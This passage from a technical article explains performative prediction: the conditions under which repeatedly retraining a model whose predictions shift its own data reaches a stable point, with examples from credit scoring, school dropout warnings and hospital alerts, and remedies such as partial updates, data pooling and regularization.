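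Some changes in the data also have no effect on the refit. Suppose deploying a new model makes certain videos appear a hundred times as often, which can move the data a long way in earth mover's distance. If the model can choose its prediction for each video separately, the best prediction depends only on how long people watch that video when they see it. Hardt shows that the refit then stays the same however the mix of videos changes, provided that none disappears. Sensitivity still counts this movement, so it can make retraining look much less stable than it is.

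Retraining can converge to a bad model even when ρ is below 1. In Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's example, the data move by 0.75 per unit of θ and the loss has β = γ = 1, so ρ is 0.75 and retraining is guaranteed to converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss on a record can change per unit change in the record. For the coin, with θ between 0 and ½ so that the forecasts are valid probabilities, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. In the bad example the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because no permitted model is more than 1 away from the stable point.

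### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of a lender shows how strict the condition can be. Of the 18,357 people in the dataset, 45% had defaulted. Applicants could game three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. The lender used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which made the loss strongly convex.

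The penalty for changing a feature rises with the square of the change, so the applicants' best response is to lower each gameable feature by ε times its coefficient in the model. Replacing θ by θ′ therefore moves each record by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, which makes the sensitivity easy to work out. Whether applicants default does not change, so the only feedback comes from gaming.

The penalty gives γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2. The guarantee therefore requires ε below about 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so at this limit an applicant facing a coefficient of 1 would change the feature by less than 3% of a standard deviation.

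Retraining converged for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met the theory's condition for guaranteed convergence, so retraining also converged in cases the theory did not cover. Perdomo and colleagues also tried taking a single gradient step in each round instead of refitting completely. This method converged for small ε too, although none of the tested values met its stricter condition.

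One likely reason is that the calculation of γ counts only the penalty. Lee and Zrnic point out that the theorem needs strong convexity only for the average loss, not for the loss on each record. In their small example, the loss curves downwards for half of the records, but the average over all records is strongly convex. In logistic regression, the records also add curvature to the average loss, so the lender's effective γ was probably larger than 0.054 and its effective ρ smaller.

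### Sensitivity to predictions

The original condition usually doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters and so there is no γ. Parameters are also an odd measure of how much a model has changed. Two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and applicants respond to what the lender predicts or decides.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure the change in the model by the mean squared difference in its predictions. Many losses that aren't convex in a network's parameters are strongly convex in its predictions, including squared loss. With this change, retraining converges when

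√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

Here γ and M are the strong convexity and the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction. The constant C accounts for how the difference between the same two sets of predictions may vary across the populations that different models produce. The new ε limits how far the data move for a given change in predictions, with that movement measured by the *χ² divergence* instead of the earth mover's distance. This divergence is the average squared relative difference between two probability densities.

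Mofakhami and colleagues had to change the distance because, under their other assumptions, even a tiny sensitivity in earth mover's distance does not guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, the model predicts (w/ε)x from a feature x, and deploying it sets everyone's feature to εw. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so the next w must satisfy

(next w) × (current w) = 3.75.

Retraining from 1.5 gives 2.5, retraining again gives 1.5, and the cycle repeats. As ε shrinks, the feature moves less, but the model multiplies it by a correspondingly larger number, so the cycle remains.

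The prediction-based condition covers more kinds of model, but it covers fewer kinds of reaction because it uses the χ² divergence, which is infinite when deploying a new model produces records that were previously impossible. This excludes the example above and much ordinary gaming. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, a new model generally moves every applicant to a new point, so the divergence is infinite however small the move is.

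Mofakhami and colleagues' own simulation uses the same credit data with a different reaction. The lender rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ. Rejected applicants return with their gameable features replaced by those of a randomly chosen person. The condition then becomes (1 − δ)/δ < 1, so δ must be above 0.5.

This version of the theorem requires that averaging two available models always gives another available model. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stable point, which shrinks as the networks become more flexible. The factor also doubles, which raises the minimum δ to about 0.67. The conference version of the paper did not make this distinction, and Mofakhami and colleagues later corrected the theorem.

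A network with six hidden units settled at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the corrected theorem predicts. But at δ = 0.67, the lender rejects at least two thirds of applicants whatever the model predicts. Most of the reshuffling then has nothing to do with the model, so the guarantee covers only fairly mild feedback. Mofakhami and colleagues also note that people often react to decisions rather than the predictions behind them, and they leave sensitivity to decisions for future work.

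Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the condition, leaving √ε·M/γ < 1. They compare predictions on the population that the deployed model produces rather than on the original population. This changes the value of ε, but the new condition is never stricter than the old one. They also prove that the new condition is tight for retraining on the latest data alone.

### Data that the model doesn't influence

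Most datasets include records that the model didn't affect. Lee and Zrnic study the case where a share α of the data comes from outside the feedback loop, which relaxes the condition to (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. For example, the linear forecast with b = −2 diverges when it influences every outcome. If it doesn't affect 60% of the outcomes, and those average 1, the slope for the whole dataset is only −0.8, and the forecasts run 0, 1, 0.2, 0.84 and settle at about 0.56.

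If the outside data stay the same, this already follows from the original theorem, because mixing in unaffected records lowers the whole dataset's sensitivity by the same factor. Lee and Zrnic mainly add the case where the outside data change from round to round, which moves the stable point. They show that the total excess loss from retraining, over always deploying the current stable point, is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point travels.

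A large share of outside data makes retraining converge more easily, but if those data fluctuate a lot, each refit moves the model toward a stable point that has already shifted. When the model has no influence at all, retraining needs no limit on sensitivity but can still perform badly, as with the seasonal product whose forecasts were always one season late.

None of these refinements covers every kind of strong feedback. Farina and Perdomo describe doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a patient's treatment. If patients' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the threshold and the sensitivity may be finite, but it could be enormous if many patients have nearly the same score. Farina and Perdomo also mention smooth feedback with ρ far above 1, for which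 even finding a stable point can be computationally hard.

### Several learners at once

A developer who keeps feedback weak might still face instability because other developers' models influence the same data. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that predict the same prices and move them by trading on their predictions. Each learner i has an influence λᵢ, which could stand for a fund's capital. Higher predictions lower the outcome, and the overall strength of this self-defeating feedback depends on the total influence L, the sum of all the λᵢ.

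Each learner has a set of feature weights that add up to 1, and it adjusts them in every round instead of refitting completely. It raises the weights that would have reduced its loss and lowers the others, with a learning rate η setting the size of the changes. Exactly one combination of models is stable, and it also has the lowest total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the learners converge to this combination if their learning rates are small enough for the strength of their influence on the data.

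They also prove a result in the other direction, for learners with two features and the same learning rate. However small that rate is, the system is chaotic when the learners' total influence is above a certain level. The weights then have cycles of every possible length. There are also uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Either a single learner with enough influence or many small ones together can cause this.

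In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, identical learners behave like a single learner, described by the weight p it puts on one of the two features. The stable value of p is 0.7. With L = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, successive updates move p from 0.2 to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and it never settles. With a smaller learning rate, p converges to 0.7. The same patterns appear when the learners estimate their gradients from small samples.

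The update rule also shows that adding a learner can make the system unstable. Close to the stable value, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). Suppose η is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1. With eight learners the factor is −0.89, so small errors alternate in sign and shrink, but with nine it is −1.1 and they grow. Each of the eight could have tested its learning rate and found it safe, yet adding a ninth would make them all unstable even if none of them changed how it learns.

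## When a stable point exists and how hard it is to find

A stable point can exist even when ρ is above 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to converge. The permitted models must form a closed, bounded and convex set, where convex means that averaging two permitted models always gives another. The loss must be continuous, and convex in the parameters. The sensitivity ε can be any finite size, but strong sensitivity can make a stable point extremely hard to find.

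### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The version with a single forecast dates from 1954. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which can't influence events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public forecast would still come true. Their example was prices. In the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, all three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. This result partly answered Morgenstern's objection to published forecasts.

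A graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, shows why. On the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, the outcome matches the forecast. The curve of actual outcomes runs from the left edge to the right edge. It can't start below the diagonal or finish above it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

A stable forecast can exist however steep the curve is. Suppose a candidate gets 90% of the vote if the forecast is 48% or less and 10% if it is 52% or more, with a straight line in between. The feedback slope on that line is −20, which with squared loss makes ρ equal to 20, but a forecast of 50% still comes true. Retraining would miss it. Starting from a forecast of 51%, it goes to 30%, then 90%, then 10%, and then alternates between 90% and 10%. If the whole drop happened between 49.9% and 50.1%, the slope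 would be −400, and 50% would still be stable. The stable forecast disappears only when the drop becomes a jump, as in the bridge example.

Only a self-defeating jump can leave a single bounded forecast without a stable value. An upward jump can't, because even if the curve jumps over the diagonal, it has to come back down without a break, and it meets the diagonal when it does.

Stability is also a weaker requirement than correct forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the 1954 results assume a forecaster who could predict the outcome perfectly in private. A credit model generally can't do that for every applicant, so even a stable model can be wrong about many people.

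### From one forecast to many parameters

With several parameters, the retraining map G takes the place of the curve. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. This would guarantee a stable point if every dataset had exactly one best fit. A convex loss can have several, so Perdomo and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set of points to each point.

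The proof uses each condition. A best fit always exists because the set of models is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous. A finite ε makes the data change continuously with the model, so the best fits to a slightly changed dataset stay close to best fits to the original. Convexity ensures that every model between two best fits to the same dataset is also a best fit.

The linear bet from earlier shows why that last property matters. Any positive bet makes −1 the best fit, and any negative bet makes 1 the best fit. At a bet of 0, every bet from −1 to 1 fits equally well, so the graph of best fits contains a vertical segment that joins the two sides and crosses the diagonal at 0. In the bridge example, the only best fit at a forecast of ½ is 0, so nothing joins the two sides and the graph jumps across the diagonal.

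Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not show that the stable point is unique or provide a way to reach it. The contraction theorem does both, but it applies only when ρ is below 1.

### Unbounded models and losses that aren't convex

If the forecast can be any number and the outcome is always 1 more than the forecast, no forecast is stable, as the earlier table showed for b = 1. If forecasts are limited to values from 0 to 10, retraining raises the forecast to 10 and keeps it there, while the outcome is 11. This forecast is stable because no permitted forecast fits better, but it is wrong by 1 in every round. A limit on the parameters can therefore create a stable point that a developer wouldn't want.

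A stable point can also fail to exist when the loss isn't convex, however weak the feedback. In the linear bet with y = 0.1θ, adding a bonus for large stakes on either side makes the loss yθ − θ². If the bettor stakes nothing, y is 0, and a full stake on either side would have a loss of −1 instead of 0, so 0 is no longer stable. After any positive bet the best fit is −1, and after any negative bet it is 1, so no other bet is stable either. The same is true if 0.1 is replaced with 0.001, a sensitivity far below the 400 at which the election example still has a stable point.

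The existence theorem requires a convex loss, so it does not directly cover most neural networks. For such cases, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker, local version of stability, which requires only that no small change to the model lowers the loss to first order. In the example with the bonus, a bet of 0 meets this requirement because the loss is flat there, even though 0 is the worst possible bet on the data it produces.

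### Jumps at decision cutoffs

Many institutions act on a score only when it crosses a cutoff, so their responses are not smooth. Farina and Perdomo argue that earlier convergence results, which assume smooth responses, therefore left out important uses of prediction in medicine and education.

Their example is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state launched in 2012. It estimates the probability that a student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk students first, but doesn't require it. If the help works, more of the students labeled high risk will finish on time, so the label will be less accurate.

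In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used a regression discontinuity design to test whether labeling students high-risk affects their graduation rates. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a student's score and gives a high-risk label if the total is below 0.785. Students just below and just above this cutoff have almost the same predicted chances of graduating, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label.

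Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the label may have had no effect. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An analysis of only the schools that actively used the system was also inconclusive. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as empirical evidence of a jump, but these intervals don't support so firm a claim.

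The evidence from one hospital is somewhat stronger. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, provides a model that scores each patient's risk of deteriorating from 0 to 100. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the model is a logistic regression on 31 physiological measures that runs every 15 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compares patients on either side of a score of 65, above which doctors and nurses received an alert and followed a shared procedure. Escalations of care were significantly less frequent just above the cutoff. Deaths did not fall significantly, and the confidence intervals for escalations included zero once the comparison extended to patients further from 65. The study also measured the combined effect of the score, alert and procedure,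 so the same score might change little in a hospital that responded differently.

Even a modest jump can remove a stable point. Imagine a group of students with identical records, of whom 77% graduate on time without extra help and 82% with it. The school helps them if the model predicts a graduation rate below 78.5%. A prediction of 77% brings help, so 82% graduate. The next model predicts 82%, the help stops, and the rate returns to 77%. No prediction is stable, but only because the cutoff lies between the two rates. With a cutoff of 75%, a prediction of 77% would be stable because the students would not get help. With a cutoff of 85%, they would get help and a prediction of 82% would be stable.

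Such jumps largely average out across a population with well-spread scores, as with the doctors' treatment threshold. Wisconsin's moderate band is about 0.06 wide and contains 6% of students, so a new model that lowered every score by 0.01 would move roughly 1% of students from moderate to high risk. If the move raised each of those students' chances of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the statewide graduation rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of the change in the scores. This feedback is weak and smooth, even if every student's chances jump at the cutoff. The distribution map jumps only when many people cross the cutoff together, for instance when everyone reacts to one public forecast.

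Delays would also make any cycle in Wisconsin hard to see. The state refits its models every year on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knows. It trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16, so schools' reactions to a score start to affect the training data about five years later.

### Searching for a stable point

When ρ is above 1, retraining may never reach a stable point even if one exists. If the model makes only a single forecast between 0 and 1, a stable forecast is still easy to find by bisection. The forecaster first publishes 0.5 and observes the outcome. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, there is a stable forecast above 0.5, and if it is lower, there is one below. Each further trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth, however steeply the outcome responds to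 the forecast.

A similar search works with many parameters as long as ρ is at most 1. The refitted model is then at least as close to every stable point as the deployed model was. Every stable point therefore lies either on the plane halfway between the two models or on the refitted model's side of it, so the developer can discard the other side and next try a model near the middle of what is left. The ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method in optimization, searches this way. It succeeds even at ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle forever, and it doesn't slow down as ρ approaches 1 from below. When ρ is above 1, a refitted model can be further from the stable point than the deployed model was, so the developer might discard the region that contains the stable point.

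Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is in general PPAD-complete when ρ > 1, so this difficulty isn't specific to one method.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution because a path must end somewhere. The path runs through a huge network of points, each with at most one arrow in and at most one out. A short computer program lists the arrows at any given point. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path from there can't branch, and it can't return to a point it has already visited, because that point would need one more incoming arrow than it has. So the path must stop, and the task is to find a point where a path stops. Following the arrows always finds one, but a program that takes n binary digits can describe 2ⁿ points, and the walk could pass through a large share of them.

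With two parameters, you can divide the set of models into tiny triangles and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which retraining moves that model. If a triangle has all three colours, retraining moves its corners in conflicting directions, so the models inside it hardly move and are approximate fixed points. You can reach such a triangle by following a path from triangle to triangle through sides that all have the same two colours at their ends.

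A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be efficiently converted into it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching alone. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

### Turning any fixed-point problem into retraining

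The proof starts with the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, the same kind as in the earlier example with the bad stable point, and assumes that deploying θ produces the data value z = g(θ). This loss is smallest at θ = z, so retraining replaces θ with g(θ), and the stable points are exactly the fixed points of g. Any method that finds stable points for every possible reaction g could therefore find fixed points of any continuous map from the set of models into itself. For this loss, β and γ are both 1, so ρ is the sensitivity of g.

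One might hope that the hard cases all involve violent reactions. To show that they don't, Anagnostides and colleagues take a hard map T and let the data respond according to

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. This map has the same fixed points as T, but a much lower sensitivity. If T stretches distances by up to a factor of 3 and λ is 0.01, g stretches them by at most 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02. The price is precision, because g moves each model only a hundredth as far as T does. To find a model that T moves by at most 0.01, you need one that g moves by at most 0.0001.

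How close ρ can be to 1 in a hard case therefore depends on the accuracy required. A model is *τ-stable* if, on the data that results from deploying it, no alternative would lower the average loss by more than τ. Anagnostides and colleagues measure accuracy by the slope of the loss, but when the loss is convex, a model that is within τ by their measure is also τ-stable. The table shows their results for different values of ρ, for a model with d parameters.

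| Value of ρ | Finding a model that is stable to within τ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) near 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but the ellipsoid algorithm takes time polynomial in d and the number of digits of accuracy |
| Above 1 by at most about τ⁴ | A version of the ellipsoid algorithm still works in polynomial time |
| Above 1 by at most a small multiple of τ | A different algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/τ, so each extra digit of accuracy is expensive |
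| Above 1 by a larger multiple of τ | PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD |

The problem is still hard with squared loss and an *affine* reaction, meaning the data are a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. The proof for this case covers values of ρ up to 1 + τ/0.0147, which is only about 1.07 when τ = 0.001.

Without limits on the parameters, a developer who knew an affine reaction could normally find the stable point by solving d linear equations. In the hard cases, however, each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, and the developer doesn't know whether its value at the stable point is 0, 1 or somewhere in between. With 20 parameters there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The theorem implies that no algorithm can find the stable point efficiently in every case unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

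Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable point can be hard even with only two parameters, if the reactions are more complicated and the developer wants very many digits of accuracy. It would not be hard with one parameter, because each trial in the halving search adds another binary digit of accuracy.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Because finding stable points is PPAD-complete, a fast (polynomial-time) general method would also give fast methods for every other problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P differs from NP, by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Faster algorithms that still need more than polynomial time, for the logic problem 3-SAT or any other problem, don't contradict that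 belief. In November 2026 Farina and Perdomo still treated PPAD-completeness as a barrier to finding single stable models, and they proposed mixtures as a way round it.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that would hold even if P equalled NP. If the developer can learn how people react only by deploying a model and finding the best fit to the resulting data, then any method needs, in the worst case, a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Faster computers and better algorithms can't remove this limit, because they can't supply information the developer hasn't collected. If the number of deployments doubled with each parameter, 20 parameters would require about a million deployments, which would take about 29,000 years at 36 deployments a year.

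PPAD-hardness applies even when the developer has an exact formula for the reaction and doesn't need to deploy anything, because the computation itself is hard. The limit on deployments applies when computation is unlimited but the reaction is unknown. A developer who knows that the reaction is affine can work out the whole formula from the average data in d + 1 suitable deployments, so the difficulty in that case is computational. The exponential limit on deployments comes from reactions with no such simple form.

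Both are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical lender faces a hard problem. In strategic classification, people change their features at some cost to get a better decision, as in the credit simulation. Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness for a variant in which the institution can also set those costs, for instance through audits and penalties. They leave open whether the usual version is also hard, and suspect that finding a stable point may be easier in that case.

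## Slower updates, pooled data and regularization

A developer whose models keep swinging or growing can change the retraining rule and still deploy one model at a time. The usual changes are to move only part of the way to each refitted model, to fit on data from many past rounds, and to penalize large predictions. Slower updates and pooled data can stop the overshooting that self-defeating predictions cause, but they don't stop self-fulfilling growth. A large enough penalty stops both, but it changes the model that retraining settles on.

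### Moving part of the way

Suppose the outcome is again 1 + b·f, and the developer moves the forecast only a fraction k of the way to its refitted value:

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)fₜ + k(1 + b·fₜ).

The stable point is still 1/(1 − b), because a forecast that equals its own refit doesn't change. But each round now multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by 1 − k(1 − b) instead of b.

With b = −2, full retraining doubles the error each round and switches its sign. Slower updates change the multiplier to 1 − 3k, so the forecasts settle for any positive k below 2/3. With b = 2, the multiplier is 1 + k, which exceeds 1 for any positive k. The refitted forecast is then further from the stable point than the old one, on the same side, so smaller steps only make the forecasts move away from it more slowly. A negative k could work, but the developer would have to know that b is above 1 and deliberately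 move away from the best fit.

Partial updates also help when several forecasts cycle together. In the earlier example with items A and B, the pair of forecasts went around a square forever. With k = ½, the pair moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.5) and (0.625, 0.625) as it spirals in to the stable pair (½, ½).

A steeper self-defeating response requires smaller steps, because k must stay below 2/(1 − b). For the election forecast whose slope near 50% was −20, the limit is about 0.095. For the version with a slope of −400, it is about 0.005, and with steps that small, a forecast that starts at 60% needs about 45 rounds to reach the steep part of the curve. As the drop approaches a jump, the limit on k approaches zero.

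### Small steps and rare releases

Gradient descent makes partial updates. The developer computes the slope of the loss on the current data and moves the parameters a short distance downhill instead of refitting completely. If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step of size η is a partial update with k = η.

Perdomo and colleagues, who call this method repeated gradient descent, first proved that it converges under a stricter limit on ε than for full retraining. With squared loss, for instance, ε had to be below ½ instead of 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) removed the difference by showing that small enough steps converge whenever ρ is below 1 and the stable point is not on the edge of the permitted range. When ρ is 1 or more, repeated gradient descent can fail for every choice of positive step sizes. This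 is a worst-case threshold. In the linear forecast, small steps fail for b = 2 but work for b = −2, although ρ is the same.

Gradient steps can also converge where partial refits do not. In the linear bet with y = 0.1θ, a stake of 0.01 makes the opposite maximum stake the best fit. A bettor who moves a tenth of the way to the best fit each time goes to −0.091, then to 0.018, and keeps switching sides. A gradient step depends on how much the bettor would gain from changing the bet, which is very little here. With a step size of 1, the stakes shrink from 0.01 to 0.009, then to 0.0081, and approach the stable point at 0.

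Developers must also decide how often to release the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare *greedy deployment*, which releases a new model after every gradient step, with *lazy deployment*, which takes many steps on data from the current model before releasing the next one. Lazy deployment can make forecasts diverge even when each step is small, because many steps on the same data approach a full refit. With b = −2 and steps of size 0.1, ten steps between releases cover 65% of the distance to the refitted forecast, and the forecasts settle. Eleven steps cover 69%, which exceeds the limit of 2/3, and the forecasts diverge.

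For self-fulfilling feedback with a slope below 1, larger steps help because the refitted forecast always lies closer to the stable point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated this case with a quantity whose mean rises with its published estimate. Greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy deployment also did much better in the credit simulation with a sensitivity of 100, far outside the range of the guarantee. Full retraining also converged in that simulation, so it doesn't test whether either schedule can stop an oscillation.

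Lazy deployment can also need fewer releases, though it uses more data. Under the guarantee for greedy deployment, reducing the squared distance from the stable point by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many releases. Lazy deployment takes only about 10 times as many if the number of steps between releases grows with the square of the round number.

### Pooling data from past rounds

A developer who keeps all past data and fits on the whole pool also makes partial updates, with k shrinking each round. With squared loss and equal amounts of data per round, the new forecast is the average of all outcomes so far, so k is 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. With b = −2, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0 and then exactly 1/3. With b = 2, they are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so pooling turns exponential growth into steady growth but does not stop it.

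Even when pooling eventually works, its early steps are large, so strong feedback can greatly increase the error before the pool has grown. If a slope of −20 held everywhere, the initial error would grow 184,756-fold in ten rounds before shrinking to zero in round 21. The steps get smaller as the pool grows, which makes progress very slow when the feedback is self-fulfilling. With b = 0.9, ordinary retraining reduces the error to a tenth of its initial size in 22 rounds, while pooling all past data takes about five billion.

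A compromise is to use only the last few rounds. In the linear forecast, averaging the last n rounds makes retraining settle for any slope between −n and 1, so adding rounds extends only the lower limit. Wisconsin already does this with its dropout model, which it refits on five cohorts at a time. Averaging helps less when outcomes arrive late. With a delay of one round, averaging two rounds works only down to a slope of about −1.24 instead of −2.

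Khorsandi and colleagues studied such windows for general models. Retraining on past datasets with any weights that sum to 1 has the same stable points as ordinary retraining. In their prediction-based condition, averaging the last two datasets raises the threshold for convergence from 1 to 2/√3 (about 1.155) if different models produce similar populations. They also proved convergence results for longer windows, but a window of two datasets gave the best threshold.

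Khorsandi and colleagues then showed that, under Perdomo and colleagues' original assumptions, there are problems in which no weighting of past data makes the distance from the stable point shrink faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ. If ρ is 0.8, the distance is multiplied by at least 0.4 per round in the long run. The same limit applies if the developer also penalizes movement away from the current model, which for squared loss is another way of making a partial update. Their worst case has self-fulfilling feedback, so pooling could still bring larger gains under self-defeating feedback.

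Their experiments used the credit simulation in which rejected applicants return with new features. They measured how much each model's loss changed once applicants had reacted to it, averaged over 500 runs. Training on two rounds of data instead of one almost halved this change in the early rounds, and some of the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows helped further, but using all past data was hardly better than using the most recent half. The time and memory needed for each refit grow in proportion to the window's length.

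Old data and small steps also make it harder for a model to keep up when the world changes for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic show that the average excess loss of greedy deployment with shrinking steps goes to zero if the stable point's movement in round t shrinks faster than 1/t by a factor of some positive power of t. A developer who expects lasting drift would need to keep the steps from becoming too small.

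### Penalizing large predictions

Regularization adds a penalty to the loss, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Here its purpose is to weaken the feedback. If the developer minimizes (y − f)² + d·f², where d sets the strength of the penalty, the refitted forecast is

fₜ₊₁ = (1 + b·fₜ)/(1 + d).

Dividing by 1 + d reduces the effective slope, so retraining converges for positive or negative b as long as its absolute value is below 1 + d. The forecasts settle at 1/(1 + d − b) instead of 1/(1 − b). The table compares the three remedies, starting from a forecast of 0.

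| Retraining rule | b = −2 (stable point 1/3) | b = 2 (stable point −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the refit (k = ½) | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.313: settles at 1/3 | 0, 0.5, 1.25, 2.375, 4.063: diverges |
| Fit on all past rounds | 0, 1, 0, 0.333, 0.333: settles at 1/3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4: diverges |
| Penalty with d = 2 | 0, 0.333, 0.111, 0.259, 0.160: settles at 0.2 | 0, 0.333, 0.556, 0.704, 0.802: settles at 1 |

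With b = 2 and d = 2, the penalty makes retraining converge to a forecast of 1, although the unpenalized stable point is −1. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 3, so the settled forecast is wrong by 2 in every round.

The harm from regularization can be small when the feedback is weak. In the linear bet with a penalty of 0.1θ², the best response to a bet is one half as large on the other side. Retraining therefore shrinks the bets to 0, which is also stable and optimal in the problem without the penalty. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. If ε is below 1 and the set of models is bounded, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε).

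The best penalty depends on what the developer wants to learn. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, judge a linear regression by its error on data that no model has influenced. They find that the best penalty is approximately proportional to the average feedback slope. In the linear forecast, setting d equal to b moves the resting point to 1, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast. If the developer judges the model on data it has influenced, and has enough of those data, the best penalty in the paper's regression is zero.

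For self-defeating feedback, the best penalty by Cyffers and colleagues' standard is negative, so it rewards large predictions. This can keep the forecasts from converging. With b = −0.25 and d = −0.25, the linear forecast still settles at 1, but with b = −0.5 and d = −0.5, each new forecast is 2 minus the old one, so the forecasts cycle.

A single penalty also can't correct feedback that varies between features. Suppose two unrelated features both have a true coefficient of 1, with feedback slopes of 0.4 and 0. Without a penalty, their coefficients settle at 1.67 and 1. With a penalty of 0.2, the average slope, they settle at 1.25 and 0.83. They are closer to the true values overall, but the second is now too low.

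### Stable signals

Hardt offers a more favourable view of the shifted resting point. His *stable signal principle*, published in July 2026, concerns outcomes that have some component the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video. If s(x) is this component in his equation for watch time, a large enough penalty makes the prediction for video x settle at

s(x)/(1 + d − b).

Each prediction is the video's quality divided by the same positive number, so the predictions rank the videos by quality even when the model's influence is much larger than the effect of quality. For b = 2 and d = 2, videos of quality 1 and 2 get predictions of 1 and 2, while their watch times are 3 and 6. Without the penalty, the stable predictions would be −1 and −2, which rank the better video last. A platform that only needs a ranking may therefore prefer the penalized model.

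Such a platform can also rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the direction of the stable signal, however strong the self-fulfilling feedback is, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. If quality contributes 10% and the model's influence 90%, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so it falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 rounds.

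If videos have different feedback slopes, the predictions may no longer rank them by quality, although Hardt extends the convergence result to this case. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and a slope of 2, while B has a quality of 1.5 and a slope of 0. With d = 2, A's prediction settles at 1 and B's at 0.5, so the worse video ranks first.

A platform that needs the unpenalized stable point can calculate it from two updates, as in the earlier test for feedback, but must multiply the ratio of the two changes by 1 + d to get b. In the example with b = 2 and d = 2, the first three forecasts are 0, 1/3 and 5/9. The changes are 1/3 and 2/9, so their ratio is 2/3 and b is 3 × 2/3 = 2. The stable component is 3 × (1/3 − 2/3 × 0) = 1, so the unpenalized stable point is 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The platform can deploy this forecast directly, but must then stop retraining or keep correcting for the feedback,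 because ordinary retraining would magnify any small error.

The calculation requires precise data, especially when the slope b is near 1. With a stable component of 1, an estimated slope of 0.9 puts the stable point at 10, and an estimate of 1.1 puts it at −10.

### Training on generated text

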